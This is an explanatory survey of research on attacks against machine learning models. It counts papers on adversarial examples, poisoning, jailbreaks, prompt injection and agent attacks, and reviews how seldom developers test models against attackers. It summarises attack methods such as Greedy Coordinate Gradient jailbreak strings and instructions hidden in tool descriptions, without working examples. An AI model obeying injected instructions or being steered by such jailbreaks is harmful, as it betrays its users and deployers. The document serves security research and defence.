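To count a whole field, reviewers would first need a *sampling frame*, the full list of papers to sample from. They must build it without search terms that favour one of the categories they want to compare. They could take every paper from a fixed set of security and machine learning conferences and journals over several years, or use a database's classification by research field, as Achuthan and colleagues did. If the list is too long to read, they can draw papers from it at random and calculate valid confidence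 intervals. A random sample of 400 papers would estimate a category's share to within about 5 percentage points.

It also helps to compare the sample with what is known about the population. Grosse and colleagues noticed early on that women were underrepresented among their participants compared with published figures for the profession, so they recruited in women's online communities. Their final sample resembled the wider profession in gender, age and education. Reviewers could compare their sample of papers with the full list by year and place of publication.

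Reviewers also need *coding rules*, which are written instructions for assigning papers to categories. The rules should settle at least these points:

- whether a paper must study a threat or only mention it, which decides whether *Securing the remote office* counts as research on AI-enabled phishing;
- whether a tool that defends against an attack counts as research on that attack;
- whether a paper gets one category or several, and where to put a paper on evading a phishing detector;
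- which version of a paper to count. Bethany and colleagues' experiment appeared as a preprint in January 2024, but Patria and colleagues count the journal version of 2025.

The rules won't remove all disagreement, so two people should code the papers independently and report how often they agree. This is *double coding*. Grosse and colleagues used it for the free-text answers in their survey. Two of them assigned codes over four rounds, discussing open questions after each, and then counted only the codes on which they agreed. For the answers about why an attack was or wasn't relevant, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

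*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Grosse and colleagues' two coders were specialists who had repeatedly discussed their codes, but they still disagreed fairly often. Their kappa values ranged from 0.53, for answers on why membership inference was of little relevance, to 0.79, for answers on why poisoning was highly relevant.

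Correcting for chance agreement is especially important for rare categories. Suppose two people code 30 studies, and one marks a single study as an attack on a model while the other marks none. They agree on 29 of the 30 studies, or 97%, but disagree about the only study that either of them put in the category. The agreement expected by chance is also 97%, because both coders rarely or never use the category, so kappa is 0. Patria and colleagues describe no check of this kind, and their count for attacks on models is 1.

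Finally, reviewers should state the denominator, the total from which they calculate each percentage. Patria and colleagues' 21 phishing studies are 70% of the 30 studies but 60% of the 35 category entries. The denominator matters even more when readers compare reviews. Patria and colleagues' 3.3% for attacks on models is close to the 4% to 5% that Achuthan and colleagues found for adversarial machine learning, but the two figures don't confirm each other. The first is a share of studies about security awareness, and the second is a share of all publications on AI and security, most of whose topics concern defence. If Achuthan and colleagues had counted only papers about attacks, the same few hundred publications would have made up a larger share.

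## How many studies are there of attacks on machine learning models, and what do they cover?

A well-known list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped growing in September 2025. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, compiled it from arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review. A research group announced a continuation in Waseda University's *New pages*, with new papers added every week. By 1 September 2026, the continuation had 2,806 papers, bringing the total to 16,503.

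Adversarial examples are used for evasion, which is only one kind of attack on models, so Carlini's list covers only part of the research. It is still far larger than Patria and colleagues' one study or the few hundred publications in Achuthan and colleagues' sample, which excluded preprints.

Research on attacks against machine learning models predates the list. In the 2000s, researchers got spam past filters by adding words typical of legitimate mail, and they deceived fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints. Interest grew after Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated adversarial examples against neural networks in 2014. The full list had more than 1,000 papers in November 2019, according to a reading guide by Carlini (2018), so it grew by roughly 180 papers a month over the next six years. The Waseda list has grown by about 240 a month, although its papers are selected differently.

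### How the Waseda list selects papers

The Waseda group uses a classifier, a program that scores each new paper by its resemblance to the entries on Carlini's list. The program first turns the text into numbers with a method called TF-IDF, which gives a word a high weight if it is frequent in that paper and rare in others. It then combines the weights into a score between 0 and 1 by logistic regression:

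score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the weight of one word in the paper. Each *w* measures how strongly that word suggests that the paper is about adversarial examples. The program learned the *w* values and the constant *b* by training on Carlini's 13,697 entries.

On papers held out of training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.998. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen paper that belongs on the list scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. The AUC alone doesn't determine how many of the papers above a given threshold are irrelevant, because that also depends on how many unrelated papers the program screens. If it screened 10,000 unrelated papers in a month and wrongly accepted 0.5% of them, the list would gain 50 irrelevant papers.

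The list includes every paper that scores at least 40%, a score at which the classifier rates a paper as somewhat more likely to be off the subject than on it. Of the 226 papers for August 2026, 55 scored below 50%. Some of these are off the subject, such as papers on a General Lotto game (a problem in game theory), measurements of the processor flaw Spectre, and a new way to train image generators. An off-subject paper on whether "adversarial self-play" improves legal reasoning scored above 50%. But a higher threshold would also exclude relevant work, such as a benchmark for prompt injection that scored 41% and a paper on a backdoor attack that scored 40%.

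Papers on other attacks on models affect the count more than these stray entries do. Among the August titles, 30 mention poisoning or backdoors, 12 mention jailbreaks and 11 mention prompt injection. One title mentions both poisoning and prompt injection, so these topics account for 52 of the 226, or 23%. The figure of 2,806 therefore overstates the research on adversarial examples alone. It probably understates the research on all attacks on models, because the classifier selects papers based on the vocabulary of Carlini's list. Only one August title mentions model extraction, and none mentions membership inference.

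### Papers at three machine learning conferences

Counts of arXiv papers include work that conferences rejected or never saw. A 2026 project instead examined all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three major machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its data end with ICLR and ICML 2026. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

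The language model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of all the papers the conferences accepted, as AI safety. Of these, 298 are about adversarial robustness, 286 about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and 199 about safeguards. Together, these three areas make up 783 papers, or 1.4% of all accepted papers.

This is probably a large undercount of research on robustness. The AI safety class was meant for work on the most advanced AI and on misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. A paper on making a road-sign classifier resist stickers has little to do with either, so the language model could reasonably have put it under reliability or general capabilities. The 2019 figures support this. The language model found only 9 safety papers of any kind among the 2,701 accepted that year, but Carlini's list already had more than 1,000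 papers by November.

The field also looks much larger in publication databases. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific research, treats adversarial machine learning as a separate topic and counts 341 English-language articles on it from 2019 to 2024 with an author at Zhejiang University in China. That is more than the 298 papers on adversarial robustness that the language model found from all institutions combined. ETO also counts articles on AI safety, evidently using a much broader definition than the conference project's. It counts 11,829 with an author in the United States, which is 21% of its total and implies about 56,000 articles in six years.

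The conference data are more useful for showing how the mix of research has changed. Adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, interpretability has 657 papers, and alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, has 457.

Research on adversarial robustness continued to grow, but its share of safety papers fell because other safety research grew faster. The language model found 114 safety papers of all kinds from 2019 to 2022, so at least 184 of the 298 papers on adversarial robustness date from 2023 or later. The conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025.

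### Attacks and defences

The arXiv lists include papers on both attacks and defences, without separate totals. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) separates the two for a smaller sample, the papers cited in 16 systematization of knowledge papers (SoKs) on the security and privacy of AI. Most of these SoKs appeared at leading security conferences.

Zhang labelled each cited paper by its main contribution. An attack paper identifies, improves or evaluates a way to exploit a weakness. A defence paper is about preventing, detecting or limiting such attacks, or proving that a model withstands them. Zhang left out surveys, datasets and papers with no dominant contribution, and counted each remaining paper once even if several SoKs cite it. The total was 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang attributes the imbalance largely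 to incentives that reward finding vulnerabilities more than fixing them.

Of the 16 SoKs, 12 cite more attack papers than defence papers according to the figures in Zhang's appendix, although the main text gives 11. The numbers of attack and defence papers were similar until about 2015. After that there were more attack papers, and the gap was widest in 2021. It appears to narrow after 2022, but SoKs take time to write and cite few very recent papers, so Zhang does not interpret this as a real change.

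Two of the SoKs have a large effect on the ratio. Suya and colleagues' SoK covers evasion attacks by someone who can't see inside the model, and it cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Li, Xie and Li's SoK covers certified robustness, meaning defences with a mathematical proof that no permitted change to an input can alter the model's answer. It cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The table shows how the ratio changes without these two SoKs. Every row except the first adds up the figures for each SoK, so a paper is counted once for each SoK that cites it.

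| Papers included | Attack | Defence | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 SoKs, each paper once | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 SoKs, duplicates included | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without Suya and colleagues | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without Li, Xie and Li | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Leaving out any other single SoK gives a ratio between 1.31 and 1.49. Attack papers outnumber defence papers in every case, but the margin could be anywhere from 10% to 92% depending on one SoK. Counting each paper only once also lowers the ratio, since it removes 18% of the attack entries and only 8% of the defence entries. This is because SoKs on different subjects cite the same attacks more often than the same defences.

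The sampling frame is a problem here too. An SoK about a type of attack naturally cites attacks, and one about a type of defence cites defences, so the ratio depends on which subjects researchers have chosen for SoKs. Zhang acknowledges that the citations show how these papers represent the field and may not match its total output.

The counts also depend on what Zhang classifies as an attack. One SoK covers tools that people use to avoid facial recognition, for example by altering their photographs. Zhang treats these tools as attacks because they make a recognition model fail, although their users are defending their privacy. This SoK contributes 48 attack papers and 13 defence papers.

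### The ratio in other surveys

Zhang also collected surveys on subjects such as membership inference, adversarial examples and language models. The text mentions 21 surveys, but the appendix lists 24. Across the 15 for which Zhang calculated a ratio, the average is 2.15 attack papers per defence paper, with a range of 0.31 to 5.13.

Averaging the surveys' ratios of attack papers to defence papers exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites 40 attack papers and 10 defence papers, and another cites 10 and 40, the totals are equal, but the ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125. Adding up the papers in Zhang's 15 surveys gives 627 on attacks and 374 on defences, or 1.68 to 1, though some papers are probably counted more than once.

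The figure is also higher because it averages the surveys' ratios instead of combining their counts, and because it leaves out a survey of machine unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data. Zhang lists 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers for that survey but gives no ratio. Including it lowers the average to 2.03 and the combined ratio to 1.45.

A survey on generating and detecting deepfakes has the most attack papers, 110, but making a deepfake need not involve attacking a model. Without this survey, and with the one on unlearning included, the combined figures are 531 attack papers and 412 defence papers, a ratio of 1.29 to 1, which is close to the 1.24 from the SoKs.

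*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence (2022)* gives a similar result for poisoning attacks, which none of the SoKs or surveys in Zhang's sample names in its title. Of the more than 80 papers it reviews, 54% are about attacks, 35% about defences and 11% about both. If the papers about both are counted in both groups, there are about 1.4 papers on attacks for each one on defences.

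### Differences between conferences

Attack papers outnumber defence papers by much more at security conferences than at AI conferences. The 16 SoKs cite 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security venues, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. From AI venues, they cite 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12 to 1. The remaining papers, which are preprints or come from other venues, include slightly more on defences (131) than on attacks (123).

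Zhang also gives ratios for individual conferences:

| Conferences | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50; IEEE S&P 3.00; NDSS 2.33; ACM CCS 1.95 |
| General AI and machine learning | ICLR 0.95; ICML 0.84; NeurIPS 0.82; AAAI 0.71 |
| Computer vision | ECCV 17.00; ICCV 10.00; CVPR 4.64 |

All four general AI conferences have more defence papers than attack papers. Attack papers slightly outnumber defence papers across all AI venues because of the vision conferences. These have the most extreme ratios of attack to defence papers, but a ratio of 17.00 can come from as few as 17 attack papers and one defence paper, so the exact figures for ECCV and ICCV mean little.

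These ratios describe the papers that SoKs cite, which may differ from what the conferences publish. Suya and colleagues' 172 attack papers alone could shift the figures for computer vision, since much evasion research uses images. Counting every paper each conference accepted would show whether the ratios hold.

### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference

No one has counted the studies in the whole field by type of attack, but the number of papers cited in a review of one type gives a minimum for that type. The following figures come from Zhang's appendix.

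| Subject of the review | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion without access to the model's inner workings | 172 | 5 |
| Evasion of camera-based systems with physical objects | 94 | Not given |
| Model extraction | 76 | 36 |
| Model extraction through physical signals, such as a chip's power use | 70 | 16 |
| Membership inference | 64 | 35 |
| Jailbreaks | 53 | 30 |

The 2022 survey includes at least 50 papers on poisoning attacks. Evasion has the highest minimum, at 172 papers, but all of these figures are far below the true totals. For evasion, Carlini's list has more than 13,000 entries, though many may be about defences. The other types have no comparable list, so we can't tell how far their true totals exceed the minimums.

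Evasion still appears to be the most studied type by a wide margin. Another type could match it only if thousands of its papers were missing from the available reviews. Poisoning is the most likely to have that many, since 30 titles in one month of the Waseda list mention poisoning or backdoors even though the classifier was trained on papers about evasion.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense (2025)*, a paper on how researchers evaluate defences against backdoors, dates the first such defences to 2018. AI and security conferences published very few before 2020, and the number rose notably from 2021.

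Among attacks that use a system's explanations of its answers, model extraction is studied more often than membership inference. An explanation might show which parts of an image mattered most, and an attacker can use it to learn about the model or its training data. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI (2026)* covers 25 studies that evaluate such attacks. Of these, 13 are about model extraction, 9 are about membership inference, and 4 are about reconstructing data or inferring a personal attribute, with one study counted under both extraction and membership inference. Extraction may not lead elsewhere, because an explanation reveals how a model reaches its answers and so helps someone who wants to copy it.

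### Images and tables

Most research on attacks has concentrated on images. In *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning*, Paracha and Arshad (2024) analysed keywords from publications in Scopus from 2000 to 2023 and found that deep learning and computer vision were the most common domains for adversarial attacks. One reason they give is that attackers can alter images.

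Models that work on tables have received less attention, although bank transactions and medical records are usually stored in tables. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning (2025)*, a systematic review, found 53 papers proposing new attacks on such models. The review excluded papers that focus on defence, test a model with existing attacks, or alter data before its conversion into a table, so the full literature is larger. Even so, Suya and colleagues cite more than three times as many attack papers for a single form of evasion.

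### Language models

Language models are now a major target. *LLLMs (2025)*, a survey of research on the limitations of large language models, searched 250,000 papers from arXiv and the Association for Computational Linguistics. It found 14,648 on limitations from 2022 to early 2025. Security was the fifth most studied limitation, after reasoning, generalisation, hallucination and bias, and its share was growing on arXiv.

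The most detailed count of attacks on language models is in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026). The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, took 932 arXiv papers from a database of research on language model security. The papers date from early 2023 to the first half of 2026. The researchers used a language model to extract the attacks that each paper mentions, and people checked samples of the results. In a sample of 200 classifications, 92% were correct.

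| Type of attack | Papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 |
| Prompt injection | 192 |
| Information disclosure, such as extracting private data | 55 |
| Service disruption, such as making the model use excessive computing power | 49 |
| Manipulating how the model selects its next words | 44 |

A paper can appear in several rows. The table leaves out attacks during training, such as poisoning, which Iyer and colleagues excluded from their classification. The extraction process found 414 types of these attacks in the same papers, so readers can't judge from the table how much researchers study them.

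Jailbreaking is so prominent partly because researchers repeatedly refer to the same few methods. One method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, calculates a string of text that gets a model to comply with a forbidden request when an attacker adds it to the request. It appears in 376 of the papers, under 29 names. Iyer and colleagues reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct attacks by merging duplicates and variant names.

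The range of attacks studied is slowly widening. In the second half of 2023, 92% of the distinct attacks aimed to get past a model's safety training. By the first half of 2026, that share had fallen to 74%, while attacks that take control of a system or its tools had risen from 5% to 16%. An attacker gains more from controlling a model that can send emails or run programs than from controlling one that only answers questions.

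### Robots

The literature on the security of models that control robots is small. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026. The surveyed systems use language models or related models to interpret instructions, understand images or choose movements.

The numbers of attacks and defences are nearly equal here, but that depends on which studies Liu and colleagues included. They marked each study as core, adjacent or an extension to the wider system. Core studies directly examine a robot or similar system controlled by one of these models, and they include 50 attacks and 36 defences, or 1.39 to 1. Adjacent subjects such as autonomous driving add 22 defences but only 3 attacks.

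Researchers mostly attack a robot's perception and the interface through which its model issues actions, but mostly defend the actions themselves and their execution. Defending the actions may stop a dangerous movement without preventing an attacker from corrupting what the robot sees. Liu and colleagues found little research on long-term memory, on the networks and software that connect components, or on trust between robots.

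### Agents

Agents are systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or other software. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) made the most comprehensive recent count of attacks on agents in *Agents of Chaos*, a systematization of knowledge (SoK) with sources up to July 2026. They screened 186 papers, security advisories and incident reports, kept 98, and identified 284 distinct attacks in them. They counted two attacks as distinct only if they work differently or enter the system in a different way.

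| Class of attack | Sources | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and hijacking of actions | 38 | 57 |
| Manipulation of tools or their descriptions | 21 | 70 |
| Poisoning of memory or of documents the agent retrieves | 21 | 34 |
| Malicious add-on skills and software components | 17 | 51 |
| Backdoors | 14 | 19 |
| Attacks that spread between agents | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks on agents that operate computers or write code | 10 | 24 |
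| Manipulation of goals and plans | 4 | 11 |

Prompt injection has the most sources, but tool manipulation has the most attacks. In one tool manipulation attack, the attacker hides instructions in the description of what a tool does. An agent reads the description when it chooses a tool and may follow the instructions, even if the tool's code is harmless.

Researchers can disagree about what counts as one attack. Two people independently coded Truong-Le and colleagues' sources and recorded 280 and 251 attacks. Together they identified 367 different attacks, but only 164 were on both lists. The researchers could compare the coders' classifications for 159 of these, and the coders agreed on 79% (kappa = 0.75). The coders were therefore fairly consistent in classifying the attacks they both found, but much less consistent in deciding which attacks the sources contained. The researchers resolved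 the differences by going back to the sources, so another team might well arrive at a total other than 284.

They also counted 452 safeguards, which outnumber the attacks. This is consistent with Zhang's finding, because one paper can propose or compare many safeguards. Of these safeguards, 247 are meant to prevent an attack and 141 to detect one. Another 48 limit the damage, for example by restricting which files an agent can open. Only 14 repair a compromised system, such as by removing poisoned entries from its memory, and 2 support wider recovery after an incident. Research on agents thus covers prevention and detection, the earlier parts of resilience, much better than repair and recovery.

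Many of the safeguards also have not been tested against the attacks they are supposed to stop. The sources link a safeguard to a specific attack in 660 cases, but they report a direct assessment in only 278 (42%). Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32 of these, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

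## How often do the people who build or publish models test them against attack?

Specialists have written thousands of papers on attacks against models, but most models come from people with other aims, such as catching malware, reading medical scans or automating office work. To find out how many of them test their models against attack, a reviewer would take a sample of papers or products that present a model and calculate:

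share tested = papers or products that report a test against a deliberate attacker / all papers or products in the sample

The reviews below give only a rough idea of what share of the people who build or publish models test them against attack, but most suggest that it is low. Only 4% of the intrusion detection papers in one review focus on robustness against attack, and the developers of 25 out of 30 prominent AI agents have published no results from their own safety tests. The share is hard to pin down because some reviewers count only papers that focus on attacks, some count every kind of robustness test, including tests with blurred images or typing errors, and some look only at papers that test robustness.

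### Models that detect attacks

Tests against attack should be most common in security, because a detector of intrusions, malware or phishing always has opponents with a reason to fool it. But researchers usually test these detectors on recordings of attacks aimed at something else. For example, they might train a model on network traffic that includes floods of requests meant to overload a server, then check how many floods it catches in new traffic. The people who sent those floods weren't trying to get past the model. An attacker who wanted to evade it might slow the flood down or mix in ordinary requests until the model scored the traffic as harmless.

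In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from the previous ten years of four leading security conferences. Ten of the papers are about detecting malware or network intrusions, and the others cover subjects such as finding software flaws and online scams. One of the mistakes is an "inappropriate threat model", meaning that the researchers ignored attacks on the model itself, such as evasion and poisoning. Arp and colleagues found this mistake, at least in part, in more than half of the papers.

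Two reviewers assessed each paper separately, and their initial agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832), so the result is fairly dependable for these 30 papers, although Arp and colleagues chose them as representative examples and not at random. Subtracting the result from 100% doesn't give the share of papers with a test. A paper marked as partly affected might include a limited test, and the reviewers could mark a paper with no test as unaffected if its claims were narrow enough to allow for the problem.

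Arp and colleagues also sent questions to 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 replied. All 49 agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the ten mistakes. They acknowledged 2.77 on average, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper. The papers discussed only 22% of the mistakes the reviewers found, so a reader would often have no warning that a detector's resistance to attack was unknown.

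A more recent review, *A Systematic Literature Review on Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ahmed, Mostafa and colleagues, 2026), covers 125 papers from January 2022 to May 2025. Five of them (4%) focus on adversarial robustness, while 34 adapt detectors to particular settings, such as cloud services, and 30 combine learning methods to improve performance. Most of the studies report near-perfect accuracy, often on datasets that are many years old, and none validated its model in a production network.

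The 95% confidence interval around 4% would be about 1% to 9% if the sample were random, but it was not. The search matched 22,558 papers, and the reviewers retrieved only about 1,300 of them. The search string may also have inflated the result. Besides terms for machine learning and intrusion detection, a paper had to contain "challenges", "limitations", "imbalanced dataset" or "adversarial attack", so a paper on attacking a detector could qualify by its subject alone.

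A paper can test a model against attack without making this its focus. For example, a paper on combining learning methods might include a short experiment on evasion, and the reviewers would still file it under its main theme. The 4% in this sample is therefore closer to a minimum for the share of papers that include a test. The true share is unlikely to be large, since Ahmed and colleagues list the lack of such testing among the field's continuing gaps.

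Chizari, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense*, reached a similar conclusion from a broader sample. They reviewed 99 studies, published from 2019 to 2025, that use machine learning to detect, classify or mitigate many kinds of cyberattack. They write that few of these studies address poisoning, evasion or backdoors, but don't say how many.

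The reviewers could have found the share of studies that tested their own models by adding one question to the form they filled in for each study, asking whether the researchers had attacked their own model. The form covered the year, field of application, types of attack, learning method, dataset, performance measures and some notes. The attack types recorded are mostly the ones that the detectors look for. Denial of service, or service disruption, appears in 30 papers, and SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands to a database through a website, appears in 26.

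Chizari and colleagues found that 58 of the 99 studies used only one dataset. Testing a detector on a second dataset shows whether it works on traffic from another network, and usually takes less effort than designing an attack. Since most of the studies skipped this easier check, probably few tested their detectors against attack.

Most studies of phishing website detectors also lack rigorous tests against evasion, for instance with disguised code or manipulated images. In a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Alam, Rahman and colleagues present PHILTER, a method that uses language models and expert reviewers to assess these studies on four aspects of how well a detector functions and three aspects of its security. They note that most of the studies report high accuracy, but that it is unclear whether the detectors can cope with evolving phishing tactics.

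Language models have since become common in security research, and *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) updated the search for mistakes to cover them. It examined all 72 papers centred on language models that appeared in 2023 and 2024 at four security and four software engineering conferences. Every paper contained at least one of nine mistakes, such as testing a model on data it may have seen in training.

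None of the nine is a failure to test the model against an attacker, so this study doesn't update Arp and colleagues' figure. The closest is training on internet data without precautions against poisoning. Evertz and colleagues wanted to add to the older list, not repeat it, so the omission doesn't mean they consider such tests unimportant.

The share of all 72 papers that test their models against attack would be hard to interpret, because about half of the papers study the security or safety of language models, so attacks are often their subject. The other half use language models as tools, for example to find or repair flaws in software. A missing test would be informative in this second half. Someone who wanted to hide a flaw could add misleading comments to the program, and a researcher who proposes a flaw-finding model could check whether such comments make the model miss the flaw.

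### Models in medicine

A medical model's mistakes can injure people, even though it may seem less likely to be attacked than a malware detector. Medical researchers use "robustness" in a broader sense that includes how well a model handles a different scanner, a new group of patients or a missing test result, so most of their robustness tests don't involve an attacker.

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models trained on medical or biological data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The numbers in the last column assume a sample of 51, which is consistent with the percentages.

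| Evidence of robustness | Share of models | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 16 |
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3% | 17 |
| Test on data from an external site, such as another hospital | 9.8% | 5 |
| Test on data that differ from the training data in a known way | 5.9% | 3 |
| Test on synthetic data | 3.9% | 2 |

A model can appear in more than one row, and the table doesn't include every type of test. No row is specifically about deliberate attack, but the first row shows that 31.4% of the models have no robustness test, so at most 68.6% can have a test against an attacker. The actual share is probably much lower, because the most common evidence is only consistent performance on several datasets. Xian and colleagues note that this isn't a rigorous guarantee even for ordinary use, since the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown.

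They would rather have developers list the problems that are likely in each use and test for those than simply run more standard attack tests. A standard test typically searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit, such as a certain number of altered letters, and the result may be unlike anything a hospital would ever see. Their example list for a chatbot that sells non-prescription medicines includes typing errors, incomplete patient information, dangerous drug combinations and questions about drugs that don't exist.

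This is a sensible way to prepare for accidents, but it can miss attacks that are rare only because nobody has tried them yet. The example also requires the chatbot to refuse requests for prescription drugs, but it doesn't include a customer who keeps trying jailbreaks until one works, although people who want such drugs have a reason to try. Xian and colleagues discuss attacks elsewhere, including a backdoor that a pattern of noise triggers in a medical image model. A developer could follow their approach and add likely attacks to the list.

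*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 publications. The reviewers recorded each combination of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness type, which gave 526 entries. Accidental changes to the input, such as noise or blur, account for 27% of them.

About 40 entries, or 8% of the total, cover adversarial attacks. All of them are among the 269 entries on deep learning, where they make up 15%. Nearly all concern images, and only one study attacked a model that processes clinical notes. Since every publication in the sample deals with robustness in some form, the share of all medical models tested against attack is presumably well below 8%.

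Tests against attack are more common in research on medical language models. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, found 33 studies that tested the robustness of such models between January 2023 and September 2025. Of these, 13 (39%) used adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Sixteen (49%) gave the model confusing or contradictory information of a kind that might come up in a clinic, and three studies did both.

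The 39% is much higher than Balendran and colleagues' 8%, but it also leaves out every study without a robustness test, and there are likely to be many of those. Chang and colleagues' search returned 5,331 different records, and they considered only 75 relevant enough to read in full. But 33 out of 5,331 isn't a meaningful share either, because many of the other records will have had nothing to do with testing a medical model. The field is growing quickly. Of the 33 studies, 27 date from the first nine months of 2025 and none from 2023.

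Chang and colleagues also judged whether each test resembled something that could happen in a real clinic. They rated 11 of the 33 studies plausible, but only one of the 13 with adversarial prompts. Of the other 12, they rated ten implausible and two mixed. This is largely because they defined a plausible input as one that a practising clinician might enter during routine work, and a clinician wouldn't normally try to deceive the model.

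An outsider might, however. One of the studies they class as implausible, by Clusmann and colleagues, is about prompt injection against models that interpret images in cancer medicine. Anyone able to alter the material the model receives could hide an instruction in it without the knowledge of the doctor who submits it. If hospitals tested only inputs that a clinician would type, they would not measure how well this attack works.

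### Frontier models

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, disclose more than most developers. They often publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. Many of these tests measure what the model could do for a malicious user, for example in planning a cyberattack. Tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection measure how well the model itself resists attack. A long system card may contain much more of the first kind of test than the second.

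ChatGPT Agent can use websites on a person's behalf. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for it covers compliance with usage policies, resistance to jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness, cyber capabilities, autonomy, and potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these seven subjects, only resistance to jailbreaks is by definition about attacks on the model.

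The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A successful jailbreak defeats this kind of safeguard, so judging the remaining danger requires testing both what a model can do and how often jailbreaks succeed.

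Companies have also published more about their plans. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that issued or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company intends to manage risks as its models improve. Most such measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law. A framework may commit a company to testing, but it doesn't contain the results. Of Staufer and colleagues' 30 agents, 15 have developers that refer to a safety framework, but only 5 come with published results of internal safety tests.

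Even a thorough test of a model may reveal little about a product that another company builds with it. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests typed by a user, and a company then connects it to a customer's email, calendar and payment account. Anyone who can send the customer a message can now attempt prompt injection. The model's developer may never have tested this combination, and the company may rely on the developer's system card. Staufer and colleagues found that most safety evaluations cover only an agent's components, such as the underlying model, rather than the complete agent.

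Almost all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Better tests of these three families would therefore benefit most of the products, but a single undiscovered weakness in one family could also affect many of them at once.

### Deployed agents

Staufer and colleagues' index is the most detailed source on what agent developers disclose. From 95 candidates, they selected 30 publicly available agents that can act with little supervision and handle general tasks. Each also had to be popular or come from a major developer. For each agent, they searched documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers for 45 pieces of information, 8 of them about safety. A second person checked each entry.

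They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. Products for businesses had the most gaps.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business automation | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only one with information for all eight entries. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information for one.

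The next table shows how many developers disclosed each measure. Several measures relate to attacks, but none is exactly a published test against a deliberate attacker.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A programme for outsiders to report security flaws, sometimes for a reward | 18 |
| Results on tests of ability, such as programming | 9 |
| Isolation of the agent from the rest of the computer | 9 |
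| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Developers have disclosed internal safety results for 5 of the 30 agents (17%). An attack test would count as such a result, so at most five agents have a published attack test by their own developer. The number may be smaller, since a safety result can also be about hallucinations or fairness. Seven agents have documented defences against prompt injection, so at least two of these have no published internal result showing whether the defence works.

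The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also develop the underlying model. These companies can test the whole product more easily than a business that rents a model. Such a business could still test the instructions, tools and permissions it adds.

Third-party testing is difficult to count, and a simple yes or no may not be enough. Staufer and colleagues found documented testing for 3 agents and no information for 23, which leaves 4 in neither group. For its Breeze agents, HubSpot reports a penetration test by the security company PacketLabs but gives neither the method nor the results. The test might have included attempts to hide instructions in customer records, or only checks for conventional flaws in the website and its servers.

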